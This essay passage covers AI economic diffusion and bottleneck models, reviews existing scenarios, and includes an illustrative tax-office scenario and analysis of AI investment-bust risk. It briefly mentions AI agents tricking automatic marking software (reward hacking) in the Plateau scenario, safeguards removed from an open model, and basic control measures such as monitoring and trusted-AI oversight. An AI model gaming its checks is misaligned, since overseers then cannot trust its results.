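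Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. Total output *Y* depends on the outputs *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of many tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. If σ is one-half, for instance, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). Ten tasks with an output of 10 each then give a total of 1. If machines make the output of six tasks infinite, the total rises to 2.5, as in the bottleneck formula. If they do this for nine tasks, the total is 10, and it becomes infinite only when they do it for all ten.

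Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain why automation has mattered so much in the past. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so an economy gains by moving more tasks to machines. In their model, if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks firms automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic".

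They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy. Even in that simulation, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

These dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti warn that their draft's numbers may change, and different readers have quoted very different ones. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cited a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Four months later, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gave growth of 13 percent by 2040 as the fastest case. Some of the difference is probably because the writers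 had different simulations in mind, but a model whose results vary this much can't show whether the transition will take decades.

### Control and the work that remains

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge partly because they think intelligence alone gives little power. Modern humans have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but control their surroundings far better because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools.

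They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at most tasks. More computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think few real tasks are like that, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They make the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

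Their other reason is that expensive mistakes are bad for business, so they expect companies to invest in controlling AI and regulation to reinforce that incentive. Many of the control methods don't require an AI to share human values. Operators can monitor a system, stop it when it exceeds set limits, grant it only the permissions it needs, or have a simpler and more trusted AI watch it.

People would then spend more of their working time specifying what they want and checking what they get. Specifying can be surprisingly hard, as anyone who has hired contractors to build software knows. Knowledge work could change almost completely without disappearing. Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but decides where the load goes.

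The paper predicts that companies will be constantly tempted to hand whole projects to AI, because doing so would often be faster, but that the added risk will hold them back. The second prediction seems like one of the weaker steps in the argument, since a company benefits from the time saved while other people may bear much of the risk.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Criminals can still misuse AI even if the companies that make it are careful. One answer is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get the most dangerous systems. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes a version by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and build safeguards into models to keep them from helping attackers.

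Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute, they argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical choke point, and they say openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that tried to enforce nonproliferation for AI would need the power to approve releases and restrict open models, and would probably need more power with each advance.

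Resilience would mean paying people to find software flaws, using AI to test the defences of schools and hospitals, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. Cybersecurity provides a precedent, since programs that find vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years and have become important tools for defenders.

This argument doesn't rest on slow diffusion, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. An attacker can do harm without reorganising a company first. One can therefore consistently accept their economic argument and reject their view of safety, as the journalist Derek Thompson does. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes a related warning from Charles Jones that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can do great damage.

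The two halves of the thesis are also in tension. If hospitals and small public agencies are slow to adopt useful AI, they may be equally slow to adopt defences against it. Kapoor and Narayanan call for heavy investment in these institutions, but admit that the US government is not known for the patient coordination this requires.

### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, the two authors and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* explains the lab's outlook with a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks.

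The top left quadrant contains people who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives here, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who also assume that capability will decide everything and so concentrate on slowing it down. The bottom right contains people who treat existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The top right is the "missing quadrant", for people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

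Kapoor and colleagues use drug trials to show the difference. Someone at the top left says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and someone at the bottom right replies that trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They want to shrink 1 − *s* in the formula.

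The quadrant is described as sparsely occupied, so "missing" is a slight exaggeration. The chart also sorts attitudes to AI rather than futures, so someone in the top-right corner could still think institutions will fail to reform and things will go badly.

### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

The obvious weakness of the bottleneck argument is that *s*, the share of a process that AI speeds up, can rise. If AI does 60 percent of a process instantly, the whole process becomes 2.5 times faster. At 90 percent it becomes 10 times faster, and at 99 percent it becomes 100 times faster. Progress could look unimpressive for years and then become very fast as AI takes over the last few steps.

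Sarma and colleagues describe how a sufficiently general system could adapt to the organisation that uses it, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, while competition pushes everyone to adopt it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations. Cotra asked in response whether skills learned where data is plentiful might transfer to areas where it is scarce. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones's model has automation arriving too late, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

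Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so better technical design can't remove them. For example, a more capable model doesn't make a patient respond to a treatment sooner. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are well known. They add that many limits should be external, because society shouldn't allow unlimited experiments on people.

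This is a good reply where progress depends on human bodies, legislation or public consent. It is less convincing for reliability and unwritten professional knowledge, which Narayanan also lists as barriers, because better AI might well overcome those. Limits that "should" exist will slow AI only if people enforce them.

A related objection is that AI could become a general worker, whereas electricity was always a tool. Thompson notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric power, but a general AI worker could help redesign the factory, or staff a new company that has no old habits. Newman suggests that adopters who ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could outcompete those who follow them.

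Narayanan answers that learning and tools limit human performance much more than biology does, so better AI makes people more capable too, and the relevant contest is between people using AI and AI acting alone. But people can lose that contest if they add nothing useful, and he and Kapoor accept that machines have surpassed humans at chess. He also argues that a world in which AIs own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, even if the AIs behaved well, and that policy should prevent it. This is a reason to want the normal future, but it makes that future more likely only if enough governments agree.

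Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that their whole view would then probably be wrong. In 2025 they gave little space to self-improvement. In their 2026 statement with Bommasani, measuring it is the first item on the research agenda, although the three also say that AI still does much worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with easily checked answers.

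People from the *AI 2027* team often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a concrete scenario because they think the exercise makes sense only within the other side's worldview. In their own worldview, very different futures are possible, depending on human and political choices. Declining is consistent with that view, but it means that the best-known advocates of a slow future have chosen not to write a scenario of it.

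## A slow-diffusion future written out year by year

Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons for not writing a scenario. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They have also called AI's social effects three to five years from now "anyone's guess", even if people had only today's systems. But without a written scenario, it is hard to judge whether AI can keep improving quickly while society changes slowly. Several existing scenarios come close to describing this combination.

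### Existing attempts

Slow Burn is the quietest of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030. AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, specialised data and current model designs. The market for AI companies falls the same year, which slows British growth but doesn't cause a recession. AI writes nearly all code, and many office workers spend their days checking on several AI agents, but organisations restrict what those agents may do. Populist parties campaign against AI. Job losses mostly affect junior staff, often because companies stop hiring them. Agents sometimes delete people's emails, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. If the obstacles to adoption persist until 2040, AI's economic legacy may be about as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s.

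Slow Burn describes a recognisable slow future, but the technology slows down too. It scores 1 for both capability and adoption on scales from 1 to 5, so a reader can't tell how much of the calm is due to cautious institutions and how much to AI that still struggles with open-ended work.

In Augmented Growth, AI becomes much stronger but society stays fairly familiar. By 2030, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. Companies mostly use it to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. People still review most work, though some lose their skills and struggle when the systems fail. The economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. But adoption scores 4 out of 5, and AI has transformed public services by 2030. The narrative leaves out how a health service could manage that in less than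 four years.

The Government Office for Science generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to more adoption. It acknowledged that law, culture or organisational problems could keep adoption low even when capability is high, but none of its five scenarios shows this happening. The scenarios also leave out new British government policies, so they never show a department making a mistake and changing its rules.

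In 2025 the non-profit Foresight Institute published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers under the title *AI Pathways*. In their Tool AI pathway, which runs to 2035, powerful systems assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The idea is to get many of the benefits people expect from AGI without building it. One proposal is for public funds to own shares in data centres and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. Nearly all the experts the project interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least in the near term. A project member later explained that most saw it as an interim stage that would give society time to prepare for AGI.

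Change is slow by choice in Tool AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow even if companies build the most capable systems they can. The institute didn't explain in its announcement of the pathway who would stop companies from selling agents, which many already do. A commenter on the announcement mentioned a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents, though the question implied a permanent ban.

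Kokotajlo and colleagues' call for alternatives to *AI 2027* produced at least one detailed reply without superintelligence. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) vividly describes ordinary life, with teenagers absorbed in AI-generated social media and trade schools full of people leaving office work. But it isn't a slow future. Employers have almost stopped hiring knowledge workers by summer 2027, and by the end of 2029 a quarter of the workforce is unemployed and the economy is growing by 20 percent a year. The scenario's limit on AI capability has also proved too low. Its best models still struggle with frontier research in spring 2027, but by late 2026 real models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

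In *AI in 2035*, the blogger stdm imagines a slower and more hopeful decade. The scenario assumes that there is no fundamental leap towards AGI and that generally useful agents take a long time to arrive, which makes slow change much easier to explain.

### Strong AI and slow adoption

The scenario from here on is an illustration, not a forecast, and its adoption figures and events are assumptions. It starts from the actual state of AI in December 2026, when AI can solve famous open problems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI keeps improving until 2040 without a plateau, so any slowness must have other causes.

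Brilliant but unreliable AI is unusually easy to use in mathematics, because a proof-checking program can confirm a formal proof line by line and a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time. A tax office deciding whether two parents really live apart has no such program to check the answer. If the office gets it wrong, a family may lose its income before anyone notices.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap. The two Princeton researchers wrote it with three of the people behind *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini. They all thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. A system can do well on average and occasionally fail far worse than any travel agent would. They also expected AI would still be unable to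 discover new science independently in early 2029. That has already proved wrong, at least in mathematics, so a believable slow future can't depend on it.

Diffusion often follows an S-shaped path, with a slow start, a faster middle and a long tail of late adopters. The logistic curve is a simple formula for this:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of a sector's work that AI does at time *t* under procedures designed for it, with people checking some or all of the results. Work that a clerk does after asking a chatbot for advice doesn't count. *K* is the ceiling, the largest share AI will ever reach in that sector. The constant e is about 2.718, *r* sets how steeply the curve rises, and *m* is the midpoint, the date at which AI reaches half the ceiling.

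The term e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)) equals 9 when AI reaches 10 percent of the ceiling and 1/9 when it reaches 90 percent. Solving for *t* puts these points (ln 9)/*r* years before and after the midpoint, so the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 2(ln 9)/*r* years, or about 4.4/*r*.

Sectors need not all follow the same curve. Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides, quoted in Belshaw's *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, suggest that AI may transform some industries rapidly while others resist for decades. The table gives assumed values for four sectors and the resulting share of work at the end of each year.

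| Sector | *K* | *r* | *m* | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% | 0.70 | 2028 | 6.3 | 64% | 79% | 80% |
| Small firms | 50% | 0.35 | 2033 | 12.6 | 13% | 33% | 46% |
| Tax office | 60% | 0.40 | 2035 | 11.0 | 7% | 30% | 53% |
| Hospitals | 40% | 0.30 | 2036 | 14.6 | 6% | 17% | 31% |

Software moves fastest because programmers can test a change immediately and undo it if it fails. Small firms don't need a committee's permission, but their owners have little time to redesign anything, and many of the firms do physical work, such as running cafés or repairing roofs. Hospitals have the lowest ceiling because so much of their work involves touching patients. The tax office starts late because of its legal duties, but nearly all its work is information processing, so it overtakes small firms by 2040.

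The most doubtful assumption is that *r* stays the same for fourteen years. If AI starts to remove its own bottlenecks, *r* will rise and the later figures will be much too low.

### A tax office from 2027 to 2040

The tax office of an invented European country with ten million people has 12,000 staff and keeps its records in a database from the 1980s.

In 2027 the office buys an AI assistant to draft letters. Security rules keep the database off outside networks, so clerks copy the facts into the assistant by hand. Letters used to take a quarter of the time spent on each case, and clerks now write them two and a half times as fast. This saves 15 percent of the total time, although the minister had promised to save half.

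Taxpayers have AI too, and by 2028 an appeal that once required an accountant takes ten minutes to write. Appeals rise from 60,000 a year to 140,000. Some are nonsense, but many are justified, and thousands of people on low incomes recover money they would never have claimed. But by law an official must decide every appeal, so the average wait grows from five months to fourteen, and the backlog uses up the time saved on letters.

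In 2029, with so many staff busy on appeals, the office buys an agent that can identify suspicious claims and freeze payments. In tests on 200,000 old cases, it catches more fraud than experienced auditors and makes fewer false accusations. The office turns it on in September.

The database has room for only one address per family, so thousands of separated parents appear to live together while claiming tax credits as single parents. The tests missed this because auditors had already corrected the addresses in the old cases by hand. The agent's log contains warnings about the pattern, but the contract makes no one responsible for reading them. By the time a newspaper reports the problem in March 2030, the office has frozen payments to 31,000 families. Correcting the cases takes months, and about 900 of the families lose their homes.

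The minister resigns, and the office turns off the agent. The supplier says, correctly, that its newest model would have caught the mistake. Few members of parliament care, because they heard much the same about the last model. At the end of 2030, AI does 7 percent of the office's work, mostly letters and data entry, and 64 percent of the work in software companies.

In 2031 parliament passes a law that requires a named official to approve any decision to withhold money. The office must also give written reasons and automatically pay compensation when it is wrong. Officials soon have 300 decisions a day to approve, and an audit finds that they typically spend eleven seconds on each. In 2032 parliament limits them to 40 a day. The agent, which is back in use, is now only slightly cheaper than the old auditors, but wrongful freezes become rare.

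The office also replaces its database. AI writes the new software in four months. Moving the records takes another two and a half years, because staff have to decide how to handle four decades of court rulings, special arrangements and corrections made on paper. Several senior clerks delay retirement because nobody else knows what the codes in the records mean.

After the move, the office can calculate most people's tax for them. By 2035 half of all employees no longer have to file a return, and AI does 30 percent of the office's work. Staff numbers have fallen to 9,500, almost entirely because the office doesn't replace people who retire. It has hired no trainees since 2031. Eleven regional offices close, including one in a town where it was the best employer for people without a degree.

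In 2036 parliament allows AI to settle appeals worth less than €1,000, as long as the taxpayer can ask for a human decision. The average wait for a small appeal falls to nine days. The software supplier doubles its price in 2037, and the office pays because changing suppliers would take years. When the system fails for four days in January 2039, hardly anyone under 40 knows how to calculate a complicated assessment without it.

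By 2040 AI does 53 percent of the work, and 7,500 people still work at the office. The main winners are the supplier, employees with simple tax affairs and people on low incomes who used to miss out on money they were owed. Young people who might have started as clerks lose out, and so do many small accountancy practices. Large companies use AI to find new ways to avoid tax about as quickly as parliament closes the old ones. The families who lost their homes in 2030 have received compensation, but for many it came after their children had changed schools twice.

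Slow adoption causes harm in the country's hospitals too. Suppose researchers show at the end of 2028 that an AI system can detect a particular cancer much earlier than doctors do, and that using it in every hospital would save 200 lives a year. If coverage rises steadily from zero to half of all hospitals over seven years, the system saves 350 people in that time, 1,050 fewer than if every hospital had used it from the start. Some of the delay may be worthwhile if it reveals a dangerous fault, but people die because of the delay even if the system turns out to be safe.

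The country as a whole grows richer gradually. If its economy grows 2.5 percent a year, the rate the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected for the United States, it will be 41 percent larger in 2040 than in 2026. At 2 percent, it would be 32 percent larger. People would probably notice the difference, but many might notice specific changes, such as the closed tax office, first.

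A tax office is a favourable example for the slow view because nobody can start a rival one. If a new accountancy firm with three people and many AI agents can serve an established practice's clients at a tenth of the price, the old practice may disappear without ever learning to use AI well. The figures for small firms are therefore easier to doubt than those for the tax office.

### What would show by 2028 that the scenario is wrong

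At the end of 2028, the curves put AI's share of the work at 40 percent in software, 7 percent in small firms and 3 percent in both hospitals and the tax office. Any of these observations by then would be strong evidence that the scenario is too slow:

- A large country's tax or benefits agency lets AI decide a fifth of disputed cases without an official approving each one.
- AI does a tenth of the work in a large national hospital system, under procedures designed for it.
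- New firms with almost no staff win a fifth of the market for small-business accounting or legal work in a large economy.
- Employment in finance and professional services falls by 5 percent within a year in a large economy that isn't in recession.
- Companies widely deploy AI that can learn a new job and do virtually everything the best human remote workers can, but faster and more cheaply.

The last of these is close to a test that Kapoor and colleagues agreed on. They wrote that if such AI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think a more gradual route to the same capability might still fit their view.

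For employment, a yearly figure is better than a monthly one. On Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a 6 percent chance that American jobs in finance and professional services would fall by more than 1 percent in any single month before 2030. A steady loss of half a percent a month would never meet that condition, but it would remove about 6 percent of the jobs in a year.

The scenario could also be too fast. If AI does less than a fifth of software work at the end of 2028, even the sector with the fewest obstacles will be well behind the scenario's schedule, and the dates for hospitals and tax offices are probably too early.

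More solved theorems and higher benchmark scores would not count against the scenario, which already assumes rapid progress in capability. Embarrassing failures by AI agents would do little to confirm it, because people who expect superintelligence also expect such failures for a few more years. At a workshop in July 2025, participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Kapoor and colleagues all expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.

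For the same reason, the scenario could pass every test in 2028 and still be badly wrong about 2040. Early on, a logistic curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint looks almost the same as one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. If the tax office's ceiling were 100 percent instead of 60 and its midpoint about fifteen months later, AI would do 3.5 percent of the office's work at the end of 2028, compared with 3.4 percent in the scenario. By the end of 2040, it would do 82 percent, compared with 53.

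## Futures in which AI progress or investment disappoints

The tax-office scenario assumes that AI keeps improving until 2040 and that somebody keeps paying for it. Either assumption could fail. Metaculus forecasters gave AI-Fizzle a 12 percent chance, yet none of the best-known scenarios ends with AI stalling.

People who expect AI to disappoint may mean one of three things. The first is a plateau, a lasting slowdown in the growth of AI capability. The second is an investment bust, a sharp fall in AI spending and in the value of AI companies. The third is a shortfall in usefulness, where AI does well on tests but badly at the messy work people want done. These have different causes, and any of them can happen without the others.

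### How each disappointment would happen

A plateau could come from diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate falls by a tenth each time its developers multiply computing power by ten. Halving it then takes nearly seven of these steps, or about four million times as much computing power. Developers may run out of good training data, chips, electricity or money on the way. Some supplies are already tight, according to *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026), an article on the latest forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Since 2024, AI investment has pushed up the prices of computer parts, energy equipment and building materials. Better methods can get more out of the same computing power, though, so a lasting plateau also requires researchers to run short of ideas.

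An investment bust can happen without a technical failure. Companies have to pay for data centres before they know what customers will pay to use them. If profits disappoint, share prices fall and lenders charge more. Companies then cancel projects, so their suppliers lose orders and disappoint their own investors.

AI's usefulness depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an expert takes an hour to write a report. AI drafts it in a minute, but the expert needs 20 minutes to check the draft and has to write the report from scratch in three cases out of ten. The average report now takes 1 + 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 minutes, a saving of about a third. If checking takes 40 minutes and four drafts in ten fail, the average is 65 minutes, and the expert would have been quicker without AI. A benchmark with an answer key doesn't measure this effect, because a program does the checking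 in almost no time.

A shortfall in usefulness is hard to distinguish from slow diffusion at first. The OECD found that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day and that most firms using it have yet to reorganise around it, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this early on, while a pessimist might conclude that the tools aren't worth the trouble. Firms that have already reorganised are the better test, because if they gain little, getting other firms to reorganise won't help much.

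### Earlier busts, plateaus and winters

During Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, Parliament authorised thousands of miles of new line. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by more than half by 1850. Companies never built many of the lines, but passenger numbers kept growing, and trains still run on much of the track from that period.

The internet boom ended in a similar way. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. Other companies bought the cables cheaply, and internet use kept growing every year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) drew this comparison in its October 2025 outlook, noting that high hopes for profits often go unmet when a new general-purpose technology arrives (IMF, 2025).

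A technology can plateau without a bust. Passenger jets fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, but airlines carry more than ten times as many people as in 1970. Concorde is closer to a case where the technology advanced but was less useful than expected. It flew at twice the speed of sound, but only 14 entered airline service.

AI has had two long slumps, known as AI winters. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Early programs had solved small puzzles but could not cope with realistic problems, which have vastly more possibilities to consider. The British and American governments cut funding after critical reviews. The second ran from about 1987 to 1993. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs made of hand-written rules, and found them expensive to maintain and useless outside narrow limits. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed when ordinary computers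 became good enough.

Both AI winters began after the technology disappointed its users, so they are poor models for a bust in which customers like the product but investors have overpaid. Research also continued through the second winter, including work on the neural networks behind today's AI.

An AI bust would probably leave less behind than the railways did, because chips go out of date within years, though buildings and power connections last longer. Trained models don't wear out, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it after its maker goes bankrupt.

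### How much revenue AI spending needs

A simple sum shows roughly when spending has outrun revenue. Let *C* be the amount spent on data centres and *n* the number of years over which the owners write it off. Let *m* be the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the write-off. The owners lose *C*/*n* in value each year, so to break even they need annual revenue *R* such that *R* × *m* = *C*/*n*, or

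*R* = *C* / (*n* × *m*).

In late 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank's *All chips in!* quotes a similar forecast from the consultancy McKinsey of $5.2 trillion by 2030 for data centres equipped for AI. Companies could still cancel much of this spending.

With *C* at $5.2 trillion, the annual revenue needed is:

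| Write-off period | 40% margin | 60% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.3 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 5 years | $2.6 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 8 years | $1.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $0.8 trillion |

The middle case, $1.7 trillion a year, is about 1.4 percent of world output. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025 and would have to double seven times to reach that level. The gap shows how much growth investors are counting on. It doesn't prove that a bust is coming, because AI revenue has been growing very quickly and no single company has to earn the whole amount.

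The right value of *n* is uncertain. According to the OECD figures in 冯's article, the computing performance that a dollar buys in leading AI chips rises by 49 percent a year. If the price of renting computing power fell at the same rate, a chip would earn only 30 percent of its original income after three years, and its first five years would bring in the same income as 2.6 years at the original price. Shortages could keep older chips profitable for longer. Buildings and power equipment may last 20 years, and if they make up 40 percent of the spending, the required revenue falls from $1.7 trillion to $1.2 trillion. But these calculations ignore interest. Repaying all the spending over five years at 8 percent would raise the required revenue to about $2.2 trillion.

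Customers can keep paying this much only if AI is worth more than that to them. The OECD estimates that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, Xinhua reports. If that held for the whole world, output after five years would be 1 to 3 percent higher, or about $1.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion a year. AI suppliers would have to collect more than the entire gain at the low end and nearly half of it at the high end. They can also take revenue from other businesses, for instance by selling advertising, without making the world richer. The gain would be about twice as large after ten years, so investors who are right about AI could still lose money by building too early.

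Some reported revenue also comes from within the industry. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026) describes arrangements in which AI firms invest in, lend to and buy from one another. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, sales rise without any new outside customer. In the long run, only money from outside these firms can pay for the data centres. Audited accounts, which companies must publish when they list their shares, make it easier to tell outside revenue from revenue that comes from within the industry.

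### Official estimates of the damage

Economic institutions treat an AI bust as a risk but don't expect one. In its October 2026 forecast, the IMF assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, but still expects the world economy to grow by 3.4 percent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The OECD expects 3.3 percent growth in both 2027 and 2028.

The IMF and the OECD have also estimated what would happen if things went worse. The IMF's *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) refers to a scenario the fund modelled in October 2025, and the OECD published its own in December 2026. 冯 quotes a more severe scenario from Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg.

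| Case | What goes wrong | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | Growth 0.4 percent lower than in the main forecast |
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy stays expensive, shares fall and investors demand more for taking risks | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Galvao, December 2026 | US shares fall 20 percent, credit tightens and data-centre investment pauses | Output 1.3 percent, or $1.6 trillion, lower in the first year |

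The OECD's case combines an energy shock with a stock market fall, so its figures don't measure the effect of an AI bust alone. Galvao's case is more specific to AI, and US growth nearly stops in it. Subtracting that loss from the OECD's main forecast would still leave the world economy growing by about 2 percent, whereas it shrank in 2009 after the financial crisis.

These estimates would be too low if the bust damaged the financial system. The IMF warned that losses could grow if technology investment fell more sharply and AI raised productivity less than expected. Galvao also expected a larger loss if banks could not operate normally. Foreigners own many more American shares than they did a decade ago, so a fall in their price would also make people in other countries poorer.

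Borrowing is the main reason to worry about the banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, will more than double their bond sales for AI this year to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. The EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, the amount they might have to pay, at just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. Much of that money would buy things they can use, so the total isn't an estimate of losses.

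Share prices could also fall further than these cases assume. In *All chips in!*, the Bank of England found that the typical AI share cost 31 times the company's expected profits for the next year, compared with 19 times for the wider index. With expected profits unchanged, AI shares would lose 39 percent of their value if they fell to the index's ratio.

An investment bust could also cause a plateau. The OECD warns that cancelled projects would leave less computing power for developing AI. With chips improving 49 percent a year, developers get ten times as much computing power in about 2.1 years if budgets double annually, but in 5.8 years if budgets stay flat.

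### The Plateau scenario

The fullest published story of disappointment is Plateau, one of the five scenarios Özcan and colleagues released in July 2025. It includes all three kinds of disappointment. Models run out of high-quality text to learn from, and artificial data is expensive and doesn't help much. Developers then train AI agents on tasks that software can mark automatically. But each field needs its own marking software, and the agents often learn to trick it, a problem known as reward hacking. Businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors lose patience.

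In *A bright winter*, the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt in early 2027 with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. The resulting model is only slightly more reliable, and the chief executive sets off a crash in AI shares by mentioning a possible AI winter in an interview. Start-ups close or become consultancies, while the largest companies survive. Small, cheap models that run on phones keep spreading, and doctors learn to double-check AI's diagnoses.

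In the plateau story's other ending, *Decentralised mayhem*, the attempt works and the plateau ends. A rival matches the new model within months and lets anyone download it. By December 2027 a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments, and by mid-2028 the US, the EU and China have banned the open release of the largest models.

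The scenario's dates have proved wrong. In it, AI progress flattens and investment dries up by late 2026, but neither has happened, and the OECD credits AI investment with supporting world growth. The scenario's account of automatic marking has held up better, since some of AI's most striking results have come in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Plateau also makes it hard to tell which disappointment causes which effect, as does Slow Burn, where the slowdown and the market fall come in the same year. Neither follows the pattern of the railways and the internet, in which investors lost fortunes while the technology kept improving. A story in which AI companies go bankrupt while AI steadily improves seems at least as plausible, and it would be unusual.

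### Who expects disappointment

Some prominent researchers have argued that AI progress will plateau. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has argued for years that models trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a working understanding of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind these models, was "hitting a wall". Progress since then has been much faster than that phrase suggested. LeCun's argument is harder to test, because a model that can prove theorems could still be very bad at physical work such as running a kitchen.

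The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI would be less useful than expected. He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 5 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over the decade. The OECD's lowest estimate adds up to about 2 percent over the same period. Acemoglu's method is sensible, but he applied it to AI that was much weaker than today's, so his estimate of the share of tasks is probably too low.

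Mainstream economic institutions now worry about a bust. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned of possible market shocks from AI after about $450 billion of AI borrowing this year. Kurtenbach reports that Athanasios Vamvakidis, a senior IMF official, called a fall in AI shares just one of several risks. In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, lists doubts about whether AI investment can last among its main concerns. A bust therefore has better support than the other two disappointments, though looking for risks is part of all these institutions' work and none gives a probability.

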